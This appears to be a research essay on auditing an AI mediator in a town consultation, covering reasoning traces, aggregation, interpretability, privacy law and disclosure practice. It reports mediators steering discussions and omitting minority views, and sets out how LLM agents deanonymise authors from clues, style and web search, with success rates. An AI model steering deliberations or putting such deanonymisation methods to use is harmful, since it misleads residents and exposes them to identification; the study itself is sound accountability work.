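Asking a mediator to reason can change the drafts too. When Zahraei and colleagues told models to think before summarising, Llama 3.1 70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported 66.7% of conflicting claims without this instruction but only 10.3% with it, often because it treated the document as fiction or parody. Betley and colleagues found the opposite in Donation Bet, where Opus models were less biased at their highest reasoning level. The town should compare drafts written with and without reasoning before requiring traces.

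A trace is still worth logging because it can give the reviewer a specific idea to test with re-runs, for example if the mediator writes that the council would probably prefer a statement about traffic. But promises in the trace to be balanced are very weak evidence that the draft is balanced.

### Building fairness into the process instead

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of their output. They propose building fairness into the parts of the mediator that people can control and checking the rest continuously.

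Aggregation is the easiest part to control. A council can choose a voting rule, publish it and explain precisely why it produced a given winner. The council can also account for the reward model's uncertainty. Suppose the model gives 21 of the 40 residents a 55% chance of preferring the efficiency draft, and the other 19 a 90% chance of preferring the fairness draft. Efficiency wins by 21 to 19 if the council counts only each resident's more likely choice, but fairness wins by about 27 expected votes to 13 if it adds up the probabilities.

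The second method makes better use of the predictions, but it can leave some residents with no effect on the result. Tessler and colleagues note that language models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English. If the reward model puts such a resident's preference at 50%, she adds equally to both totals. A good aggregation rule explains how the ballots produced a winner, but it doesn't explain the ballots or the drafts themselves.

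Showing residents their predicted rankings deals with the ballots more directly. A resident can correct a wrong prediction without knowing why the model made it. The system could also show her a question when its prediction is uncertain. Reading all the drafts would take time, since 16 of average length come to about 2,000 words. The council could instead show each resident only the predicted winner and the highest-ranked draft with a different framing.

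The council should not treat residents' satisfaction with AI-assisted deliberation as proof that it worked. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money between charities. Participants preferred discussions with an AI facilitator, mainly because those discussions felt inclusive, but neither surveys nor transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. Facilitation did not significantly improve consensus, and the paper also reports measurable steering.

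The embedding analysis from the Habermas Machine trials, which placed texts on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", can check many drafts quickly. Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves a new framing that is more than an average of the original opinions. The town could instead build a scale from efficiency to fairness, using example texts that residents had approved. This would help it detect lopsided batches of drafts but wouldn't explain what made them lopsided.

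The last proposal is a hierarchy in which a thousand residents would form 100 tables of 10, each with its own statement. The mediator would combine these into 10 cluster statements, then one. A resident could follow her point through three short texts and see where it disappeared, which is far easier than searching a thousand submissions. However, the same model might write at every level, and losses would compound. If each level kept a minority's point 80% of the time, the point would survive all three only about half the time.

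Some evidence suggests that structure helps. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that ordinary summaries underrepresented people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Organising the material by issues, positions, arguments and proposals largely fixed this in every model tested, but differences between speakers of different languages persisted. Somebody also has to choose the issues, and if the town's list had no heading for affordability, a hierarchy built from it would omit affordability at every level.

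### What interpretability tools could add

Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. If their tools could identify what caused a framing, a reviewer with an open-weight model might not have to rely on the explanation the model generates.

Current tools are not good enough to show why one framing was chosen over another. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 did.

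The researchers then asked another AI agent to predict the effects of such edits, with or without three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output included an explicit cause in only 0.6% of cases.

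This test excluded methods that alter a model's activations, and those methods might do better. The tools have also helped researchers find behaviours that developers had deliberately trained into a model, so they could help if the town suspected tampering. For most questions about framing, re-runs are a better use of the reviewer's time. A complete investigation with prompt edits cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1–2.

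The reviewer could also ask the mediator how it would have responded to a different prompt. Models trained to make such predictions about themselves became much better at it. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted those responses equally well, so there was no evidence that a model has special knowledge of what causes its own responses.

### Whether human facilitators do any better

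A defender of AI mediators could reply that people can't fully explain their framings either. A human facilitator who writes an efficiency statement may sincerely believe it reflects the meeting, when the real cause was someone talking loudly near the front. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, accepts that people's explanations are often "post hoc rationalisations at best". If the town trusts a facilitator who can't give a causal account, it seems inconsistent to demand one from a machine.

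One advantage of an AI mediator is that, as long as the model is available, a reviewer can remove one resident's opinion and have the mediator write the statement again hundreds of times. A human facilitator can't do this because they would remember the meeting.

The comparison is less favourable to the model on responsibility and scale. Residents can question a facilitator, who has to defend the answer and may lose the next contract, whereas a model can produce endless explanations and face no consequences. Facilitators also differ from one another, so their biases may partly cancel out across a country, but a hundred towns using the same model could all get statements biased in the same direction. The sensible response is to have a named official adopt the statement and answer for its framing, whether a person or a model drafted it.

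*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opaque government is illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have duties in the relevant sense. This is a fair point about software, but it doesn't excuse the council, which has duties to residents and chose to use the software.

### A public reason instead of a cause

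Another argument is that residents need a reason for the text that they can contest, not an account of what caused it. The council might say that it adopted the efficiency statement because 31 of 40 residents endorsed it and it mentions every concern that at least five people raised. Residents can check both facts and argue that the selection rule was bad. A complete account of the model's parameters would not help them make that argument.

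The reason given for choosing a framing has to cover the procedure as well as the result. In an earlier version of *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar sets a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that power over them is legitimate. The 2022 version adds that a "mere justification", which shows only that a decision was acceptable, can't meet this standard. People also need to know who decided, by what procedure and on what evidence. A good log contains most of this information.

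Endorsement by 31 residents is not enough to establish legitimacy either. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises theorists who equate public acceptance, fairness or accuracy with legitimacy. Similarly, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland point out in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that a manipulative system could be completely transparent about how it works and still undermine deliberation.

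Residents may also object to the aim itself. Zaghouani reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. A resident who would rather the council hear a clear disagreement can make this objection only if the council has stated its aim.

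The cause of a framing still matters when the public reason for it may be false. Suppose the council says that the statement stresses efficiency because residents did. The reviewer can re-run the mediator with every submission replaced by one about the cost to low-income commuters. If it still writes drafts that stress efficiency, the council's reason can't be right, and residents have enough evidence to reject it even though the re-run doesn't show what happened inside the model.

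The council can also ask residents to choose between the framings, which would give it a specific reason for the one it uses. It would show them the best efficiency draft beside the best fairness draft and ask which should go to councillors. If no draft uses the fairness framing, the council will have to request one or ask a resident to write it. If the efficiency draft then wins by 25 votes to 15, the council can say that residents preferred it to a specific alternative. Anyone who thinks the ballot should have included a third framing can say so before councillors vote.

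## Privacy costs of publishing the record

Most tests of the town's mediator need the residents' submissions exactly as written, and these may describe people's jobs, health and families. Removing the names protects people much less than it did a few years ago, because an AI agent can now search the web for the author of an anonymous text at a cost of about a dollar.

### What a full log exposes

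A resident who answers a question about traffic may explain that she cleans at the hospital, can't afford £5 a day and has a son at a school across town. Her critique might add that her supervisor refuses to change her shift. If the council publishes the log, it also publishes details about her son and her supervisor, who never agreed to take part.

Rankings can expose people too. There are about 21 trillion ways to order 16 drafts, so a full ranking works almost like a signature. A campaigner could tell a resident to rank the drafts in a certain order, then check the published log for that ranking.

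The time a person takes to vote is a weak clue to whether they sided with the minority. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) analyses 118 discussions on Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's statements. Votes on the minority side took longer than ten seconds 24.9% of the time, compared with 18.1% on the majority side. A log with exact times would contain this clue for every vote.

The reward model's predictions are a different kind of personal data because residents didn't write them. If the log includes a prediction that resident 17 would probably prefer a draft opposing the charge, readers may take this as her opinion even if the prediction was wrong.

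People may also regard their early thoughts as private. *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (2026) describes a tool that helps people turn a first reaction into a message. One participant compared publishing to showing the formula and answer to a maths problem but not the mistaken working. If the town's software helps residents write, the council should not publish the drafts they abandoned.

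### How an author can be found without a name

Suppose the council replaces the cleaner's name with "resident 17". Someone could still find her as follows:

1. Collect the clues in her text. In a town of 60,000 adults, perhaps 120 clean at the hospital. If a tenth of them start at 5:15, that leaves 12, and perhaps only one of the 12 lives near the bus stop she mentions.
2. Link her contributions. The log may use the number 17 for her opinion, critique and votes, so clues from one add to clues from the others. If the council removes the numbers, similar content can still connect the texts.
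3. Compare her style. Spelling habits, punctuation and the frequency of small words such as "but" can match an anonymous text to her emails or posts.
4. Search other public data. She may have complained about the same bus in a local Facebook group under her own name.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated much of this process. A language model extracts the clues from each profile, and software converts them into vectors and finds the most similar candidates. A model then picks the best match from a shortlist. The last step estimates confidence in each match so that the attacker can discard doubtful ones.

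In one test, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and tried to match the two parts among 10,000 candidates. The method matched about a third of users, and 99% of its guesses were correct. It relied mainly on what people wrote about, and the researchers left combining this with writing style for future work. The share of users it matched fell as the number of candidates grew, so matching should be easier within a town than across the whole internet. The cleaner's supervisor, who knows the rota, might be able to identify the cleaner without software.

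### Recent experiments on published interviews

Earlier studies showed that language models could infer a person's location, occupation or income from ordinary posts. Researchers have since tried to name the person who wrote the posts.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI. It had redacted some details. For *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected 24 interviews with scientists who mentioned published work and had an AI agent search for the publications. After checking the most confident answers by hand, Li accepted matches for six of the 24. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee, while others only narrowed the possibilities to a team. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

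Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews and judged that it had identified nine people correctly and two wrongly. They also tested it on 338 profiles from the technology forum Hacker News. The owners had linked to their LinkedIn pages, but the researchers first removed those links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 of the owners correctly and 25 wrongly, and each profile cost $1–4 to process. People who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than those who try to stay anonymous.

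In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. They generally accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, and ended with 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, because the real identities are not public.

To measure accuracy, Wen and Li wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best models each identified 47–48% of these people. Three open-weight models correctly identified 15–28% without web search, using what they had learned in training. For six of the search-enabled models, 89–97% of the answers they marked as high-confidence were correct, so an attacker could tell which results to trust.

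These percentages don't transfer directly to a consultation. Everyone in the synthetic set had a public profile, and the results still varied greatly by occupation. When only confident answers are counted, the models found about half the professors but only 6% of the actors. A hospital cleaner may have left few traces online, while a shop owner or head teacher has probably left many.

Wrong answers can also cause harm. When a model had retrieved the right name but did not give it as its answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. In the town, another cleaner at the same hospital could be blamed for the complaint about the supervisor.

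### Whether publication changes what people say

People may give a council different opinions if it announces that it will publish the full record. In Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht's *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions* (2026), 298 students at the University of California, Berkeley, voted on whether transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's college sports. The researchers told some that their votes would stay anonymous and others that fellow students would see their names and votes.

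| | Anonymous | Public | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Voted for the socially controversial option (against participation) | 43.4% | 22.9% | 42.5% |

Making votes public reversed the majority among those who voted. In the threshold group, each voter chose how large a share had to vote the same way before the software would reveal her vote. This removed the distortion, and a third of the participants still had their votes published. A council could offer residents a similar choice, such as publishing their opinions under their names only if at least ten others made the same point.

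Morales and Samahita's *Conformity and Silence* (2025) found a smaller effect from a milder prospect of publicity. In US online experiments on gender and race, only 24% of participants would let the researchers post their opinion with their name. Knowing that their opinion might be published moved participants' stated views towards the liberal side by 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shift was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

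Delaying publication does not necessarily prevent such effects. The committee that sets US interest rates (the FOMC) learned in 1993 that transcripts of its meetings existed, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish future ones with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that meetings became more scripted and less interactive. Less experienced members used less dissenting language when discussing policy, but they also brought more figures to the discussion of the economy, and their contributions had more influence on colleagues. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

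None of these studies tested an anonymous log of a mediated consultation. A congestion charge carries less stigma than the subjects in the two experiments, so the average effect in the town may well be small. The greater risk is that a few people with unusual reasons will leave them out. If the cleaner writes only "the charge is too high" and leaves out the early shift, the mediator can't mention it, and a reviewer will find nothing wrong with a statement that omits it.

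### What each remedy takes from a reviewer

| Remedy | What the public receives | What a reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Submissions without identifying details | Exact reproduction, and perhaps the details behind a framing |
| Paraphrase | The same points in different words | Exact reproduction, and evidence about the effect of wording |
| Aggregate release | Counts of themes and votes | Re-runs, and any point outside the chosen themes |
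| Differential privacy | Counts with random noise added | Re-runs, and precision about small groups |
| Synthetic inputs | Invented submissions that resemble the real ones | Evidence of what happened to real opinions |
| Delayed release | The whole log, but later | The chance to object before the decision |
| Secure access | Findings from vetted auditors | The ability of anyone else to check them |

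Wen and Li tested several ways of editing text on 143 of their synthetic interviews, chosen from those that at least one model had already identified. The figures are averages over 12 model configurations:

| Version of the interview | Correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Original | 75.1% |
| Names and similar entities masked | 62.0% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 45.9% |
| Riskiest passages redacted | 35.1% |
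| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking alone did little because ordinary details, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time, can identify someone without a name. The most successful model still identified 85.3% of people after masking. Adding false details worked better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. A council could hardly use this method, since it would be publishing things that residents never wrote.

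Rewriting also raises the problem of framing again. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method in which a model first identifies an interview's main topic, then selects which details to preserve and which to generalise. If the model identifies traffic as the cleaner's main topic, it treats her shift and wages as background, and might change "I start at 5:15 and can't afford the charge" to "I commute by car and have concerns about cost". The anonymised file would then contain less support for a fairness draft than the original. Reviewers should therefore ask for the anonymiser's prompt and model version as well as the mediator's.

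Aggregates work well for votes. The Schulze method needs only head-to-head totals, so the council can publish these for all 120 pairs of drafts without publishing anyone's ranking. Reviewers can use the totals to recalculate the winner, but they can't check that the council added up the ballots correctly. Totals from a group of five can also reveal individual votes, because a 5–0 result shows which of the two drafts every member preferred.

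Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on what a release can reveal about one person. Let D and D′ be two sets of submissions that differ only in whether they include one resident. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, including the cleaner can't make any result more than about 2.7 times as likely.

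For a simple count, the council can meet this standard by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. If eight residents mention early shifts and ε is 1, the published number will be within three of the truth about 95% of the time. At ε = 0.1 that margin grows to 30, which makes the count useless with 40 residents. Each further count also weakens the protection. If one resident could affect 20 counts, each released at ε = 1, the guarantee for the whole release would weaken to ε = 20, which is practically none. The method suits a national consultation much better than a town's. As Lermen and colleagues point out, it was also designed for structured databases, so it offers no simple way to release the cleaner's own sentences.

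Synthetic submissions let reviewers test the mediator's general tendencies, but they are not automatically private. Models could identify nearly half the people behind Wen and Li's synthetic interviews. To avoid exposing real people this way, the council would have to invent the people as well as the wording.

Delaying publication protects residents from an angry reaction during the consultation. However, identification may become easier while the council waits, because models improve and people post more about themselves. On the 143 unedited interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42%, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. A long delay also makes it more likely that the provider will withdraw the mediator's model before anyone can test it.

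### Why a redacted input breaks exact reproduction

Suppose the cleaner wrote, "I clean at St Anne's and start at 5:15, but the first bus from Mill Lane gets in at six," and the council published, "I work at [employer] and start early, but the first bus gets in too late." A human reader would get much the same point from both versions, but the redacted one gives the model a different sequence of tokens, so the model calculates different scores for every word it writes.

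In the earlier sampling example, "fair" beat "efficient" by 2.5 to 2.1. If the redaction lowers the score for "fair" by 0.5, "efficient" wins by 2.1 to 2.0. The rest of the draft then continues from a different word, even though the reviewer used the right model, settings and seed. The reviewer can't tell whether the redaction caused the mismatch or the council altered the draft. Token-level verification has the same problem, because it also needs the exact input.

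The council can avoid this by redacting before it runs the mediator. It would show each resident the edited version of her opinion, let her correct it, and give the mediator only the version she approved. The council would then publish the same text the mediator received, and reviewers could reproduce the drafts from it. The mediator would have fewer details, but the resident could decide whether "start early" was enough to make her point.

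If the council has already used the original text, it can generate 400 drafts each from the original and redacted versions and publish how often each framing appears. Similar results would suggest that outsiders can use the redacted file to test framing, though not for exact reproduction.

### Consent, withdrawal and European law

Anthropic's interviews led to a dispute about consent. According to Li, the script for the general workforce told participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Anthropic told Northeastern Global News (2026) that participants had known their responses would become public. The company told Li that its redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Both accounts can be true, since a person may agree to publication without realising that a stranger could identify her.

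If the council plans to publish residents' exact words, the town's consent form should therefore say so and warn residents that someone may recognise them. The form could ask separately for permission to publish the opinion, the critique and the votes. Residents who refuse publication should still be able to take part, or the council will lose the people with most to fear from exposure.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats political opinions, health information and religious beliefs as special categories of personal data. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. A resident's view on whether a council should charge drivers would probably count as a political opinion, and if she explains that she drives because of a disability, she also discloses health data.

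The EU's highest court considered a similar set of comments in September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, an EU agency invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation and passed coded comments to a third party, according to CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025). The court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). But Jones Day (2025) notes that coded data of this kind is not always personal data for the recipient.

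This distinction favours releasing the log to a limited group. An auditor in another city, bound by contract and without the list of names, may have no realistic way to identify the cleaner, but her supervisor might if the log is on the council's website. The court also held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the council needs to decide who will receive the log before residents start writing. The rules may become clearer, as European regulators were consulting on draft anonymisation guidelines in August 2026, according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026).

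Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time and can often have their data erased, with exceptions including some public tasks and archives. These rights conflict with an append-only log. The closest official guidance is on blockchains, published in final form in July 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the EDPB does not accept the technology as an excuse, and that people must still be able to have data corrected and erased. heise online's *Right to erasure* reported that an earlier version advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles.

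The council can reduce the conflict by keeping residents' words out of the chain. It stores each submission in a separate file with its own random number and adds only a fingerprint of the two together to the chain, as with the commitment to the prompt. If the cleaner withdraws, the council deletes her text and the number. The chain stays intact, and reviewers can still see that an entry existed and when the council erased the text, but they can't recover what she wrote or reproduce any draft that used her opinion. The council's lawyers would need to decide whether the remaining fingerprint still counts as personal data.

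If a participant withdraws before the mediator runs, the council can leave her opinion out. If she withdraws afterwards, her point may already be in the group statement, and the council can't recall copies of the log that other people have downloaded. The form should explain both limits.

### Full publication or tiered access

The best argument for full publication is that the council has a motive to hide its mistakes. If it decides who may see the submissions, it can choose friendly auditors, give them too little time or call an embarrassing file private. With the full log online, the campaign against the charge can run its own tests, and a resident can discover that 12 neighbours made a point missing from the statement. Participants in the study *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) wanted evidence trails and credible oversight, and some wanted to hear what others had said. They warned that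 obscuring the process invites suspicion.

Those participants used local elections as their standard of legitimacy. Elections have public counts and identifiable officials, but also secret ballots. This supports tiered access, in which different people see different parts of the record. The people who most need protection are often those whose views a mediator is most likely to omit, such as the cleaner. If full publication keeps her from explaining her situation, reviewers won't find her argument even in a complete record of the consultation.

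Tiered access is the better choice for the town, provided that the council does not control it alone. The public would get the prompts, model version, settings, voting totals, human edits and all the drafts, after a check for personal details that the mediator copied. The public would also get the submissions of residents who agreed to publication. Each resident would see her own entry, including the reward model's predictions about her. Auditors would read the original submissions on a secure machine and take away only counts and short findings. Wen and Li chose a similar arrangement for their data. They did not release the synthetic interviews, and are designing a hosted service that lets other researchers run tests under controlled access.

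The campaigns for and against the charge should each name one auditor, and the council should not be able to block the auditors' findings. Outsiders could propose tests for the auditors to run, such as removing the early-shift workers' opinions and recounting the fairness drafts. Residents would still have to trust the auditors, but each side would have chosen one.

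## What is disclosed in practice, and whether anyone uses it

Few organisers publish anything close to the log the town would need. One of the fullest public records of an AI mediator comes from a research experiment, the Habermas Machine. Much less is published about individual runs of the tools that governments use in real consultations. Even a full record is of little use if nobody reads it, and some of the best evidence on whether people do comes from a law about hiring software.

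### What existing projects publish

Tessler and colleagues released the Habermas Machine's questions and the data they collected. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) gives the licences, which let anyone reuse the data and code. *Habermas Machine Dataset*, a third-party description, lists four files, which contain participants' comparisons of candidate statements, final rankings, ratings of statements and survey answers. It does not describe any of the four as a file of the drafts that lost the simulated election.

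An explainer on the forum LessWrong, *Habermas Machine*, adds that the data used to tune both models is public too. It also notes that the team trained the generative model only on statements that people had rated above 5 out of 7 for quality, but that the published paper does not make clear what share of statements passed. A reviewer can study what participants wrote and chose, but can't rerun the tuned mediator because Google has not released Chinchilla's weights.

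The explainer also presents inputs and outputs side by side, so a reader can spot ideas that no participant suggested. In one published session about compulsory voting, the winning statement included a proposal that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion, which none of the participants had suggested. It may have been a helpful compromise, but a councillor who read only the statement would have taken it for the group's own idea.

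Jigsaw, an incubator within Google, published the code of Sensemaker, a set of tools that sort large numbers of comments into topics and summarise them. Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation* describes its use in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in February and March 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents took part, submitting thousands of ideas for the area's next 25 years and voting on them more than a million times. A design studio then used Sensemaker to produce an interactive public report. Afterwards, 90% of the local leaders surveyed said they understood the community's wishes better, but they had little way of knowing what the report had left out.

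Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes several rules that a reviewer could check. When the software looks for common ground, it ignores statements with fewer than 20 votes. It cites the statements behind its summaries of agreement and disagreement, so readers can look up the text and the votes. One short overview covers only the five subtopics with the most statements, so smaller subtopics appear only further down. Jigsaw also supplies a program that repeats the summary many times, so a reviewer can easily check how much the results vary. In Jigsaw's own tests, about 90% of comments landed in the same topics from run to run.

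Open code does not show how a particular organiser used it. The instructions Jigsaw publishes with the code include settings that hide chosen topics or opinions from the public report. An organiser may have a good reason to use them, such as removing spam. But a resident who read all the code would learn only that a council could hide a topic. They would need the council's settings file to find out whether it had.

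Go Vocal, which sells a participation platform to governments, discloses the models behind each feature. Van Mechelen's *On how Go Vocal uses AI* lists GPT-5.4 as the main model for summaries, with GPT-4o-mini as an alternative where cost or regional availability requires it. A resident could not tell from this which model summarised her town's consultation. The page lists the models in use today, and Van Mechelen warns that they will change, so it is not a reliable record of which models ran last year.

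Go Vocal also explains how it chose its summarisation prompt. It built 11 datasets from customers' real projects, tried nine versions of the prompt on several models and kept the combination of prompt and model that scored best. The checks it lists are whether a summary refers to real inputs, avoids invented references and stays in the original language. A summary could pass all three and still omit the views of a whole group, such as low-income commuters. The page doesn't include the text of the chosen prompt or the scores.

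| Item | Habermas Machine | Sensemaker in Bowling Green | Go Vocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' input | Released as research data | Ideas and voting results in a public report | Visible to administrators on the platform |
| Prompts | Code is public, but much of the behaviour comes from training | In the public code | Number of versions tested, but no text |
| Model | Named, but outsiders can't run it | "Gemini", with no exact version in Jigsaw's account of the project | Named for each feature, current models only |
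| Drafts | Statements that participants compared | Some intermediate summaries, which the software does not show to readers | None on the company's page |
| Link from summary to input | Readers have to compare the texts themselves | Citations to statements and votes | Icons that lead to the inputs used |
| Tests | Results in the research paper | Stability figure and a program for repeating runs | Method described, without scores |
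| Human changes | No editing step | Settings can hide topics | Administrators can accept, modify or reject results |

Consult, the British government's tool for analysing consultation responses, resembles Sensemaker in this respect. Its developers have published the code and prompts for ThemeFinder, the package that finds the themes. Officials review the themes before the software sorts the responses, so anyone checking the analysis would also need a record of which themes officials merged, renamed or deleted in each consultation.

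*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) discusses Engaged California, a state programme whose first topic was rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Weinberg considers AI deliberation tools valuable because they can organise thousands of contributions, but he finds that publicly sponsored consultations still largely fail to show participants how the software categorised their input or to let them flag mistakes. The projects above have mostly published what a developer would want to know. The citations in Sensemaker and the links in Go Vocal, the simplest items in the table, are the most helpful to a resident who wants to know what happened to her comment.

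### What government rules require

In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It applies to large language models that US federal agencies buy, and requires them to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

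- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores
- resources that help users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

System prompts are not on this list, but an agency may ask for them under an optional, "enhanced" level of transparency, along with content filters, the vendor's bias tests and any changes made by a reseller. OMB advises agencies to avoid requesting sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. Vendors disclose this information to the agency, not to the public. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

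Under the neutrality principle, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". On a plain reading, a slant can be acceptable if the user can easily see it, though this makes sense only if users actually look. Under a similar rule for town councils, the openly slanted prompt for the congestion charge might pass as soon as the council put it online.

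Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that OMB sets no minimum level of detail for the cards, so they could become "a high-level bureaucratic exercise with generic answers". She notes that xAI's updated card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". Vendors also evaluate their own models and receive the complaints about them, so other users may never learn that someone has reported the same fault. Hickok is not neutral, since her organisation had lobbied OMB for stricter rules, but the text of the memorandum supports her point about the cards.

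Agencies can ask for more through their contracts, as the US Department of Energy did in a standard clause issued in May 2026. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to test for bias, check their compliance every year and provide features for logging and auditing interactions. If they break the clause and don't fix the breach in time, the department can withhold payment. Contractors must also pass the same terms on to their subcontractors, which would help with the chain of hidden instructions that a town's supplier might face.

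Even this clause has gaps that a council should not copy. On request, a contractor must give information "sufficient to describe" the system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour, which may fall short of the full text. It must also give notice before materially changing the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation. System prompts are not on that list, so a contractor could argue that it may rewrite one without giving notice.

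The Australian Government's *Transparency and explainability* tells agencies to document the models they use, including their versions, creators and owners. It also warns that prompts, inputs and raw outputs, which make up much of a deliberation log, may be Commonwealth records under the Archives Act 1983, and that agencies may have to keep them for set periods. If drafts count as records, this would stop an agency from deleting the ones it disliked.

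An agency can keep a record without publishing it. The Australian guidance suggests that agencies publish a system's purpose, an overview of the model, its benefits and risks, its training data sources and a contact. It does not suggest publishing prompts or outputs, and it allows agencies to withhold details if the project is still experimental or if publication could harm commercial competitiveness. A first trial of an AI mediator could easily meet both conditions. The archive would still help a court or an inquiry years later, but by then the congestion charge would have long been in force.

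### Requests for officials' chatbot prompts

The mediator's log also doesn't cover officials' separate use of chatbots. A councillor's adviser might paste the finished statement into ChatGPT and ask what the council should do about it, in which case AI would shape the framing a second time. Outsiders can try to obtain records of these chats through freedom of information laws.

AlgorithmWatch looked at how well this works in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In Britain, the magazine New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT prompts of the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. There were seven, including a request for suggestions of podcasts he might appear on and a question about why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

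AlgorithmWatch then asked German ministries for the prompts of the chancellor and two ministers. The digital ministry answered that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used AI chatbots in his official role. But Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts, usually going back and forth four or five times. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, and the chancellery missed its deadline.

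The two accounts of Wildberger's habits can both be true only if structuring his thoughts is not part of his job, which AlgorithmWatch reasonably finds hard to accept. The case shows that disclosure depends heavily on who decides whether a record is official. If the town wants such conversations in its log, it should say before the consultation that any chatbot conversation about the residents' statement counts as a record, whichever account or device the official uses.

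### How disclosure becomes a ritual

Suppose the council publishes everything, including a 900-page log that it puts on its website on Friday evening, and votes on Monday. The communications office correctly tells a local reporter that the process was fully transparent. One resident finds that the off-topic filter discarded a draft about buses. She emails the council, which thanks her but does nothing more, so the log has had no effect even though the council followed every rule.

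Michael Power described the general problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had grown rapidly in British hospitals, schools and other public services, and Power argued that many of these audits examined an organisation's control systems instead of its work. An auditor could confirm that a hospital had a procedure for reviewing quality without finding out whether patients got better. Organisations responded by making themselves auditable. Some kept the audit paperwork separate from their real work, which Power called decoupling. In others, audits changed the work itself, and staff began to do whatever was easiest to document, which he called colonisation.

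Both decoupling and colonisation could happen when a council uses an AI mediator. In a decoupled council, one employee would maintain the log and take no part in the decision. A colonised council might avoid steps that were awkward to record, such as phoning a resident who found the website confusing. It might also prefer a model with repeatable outputs to one that represented minorities better, because it is easier to show an auditor that two outputs match exactly.

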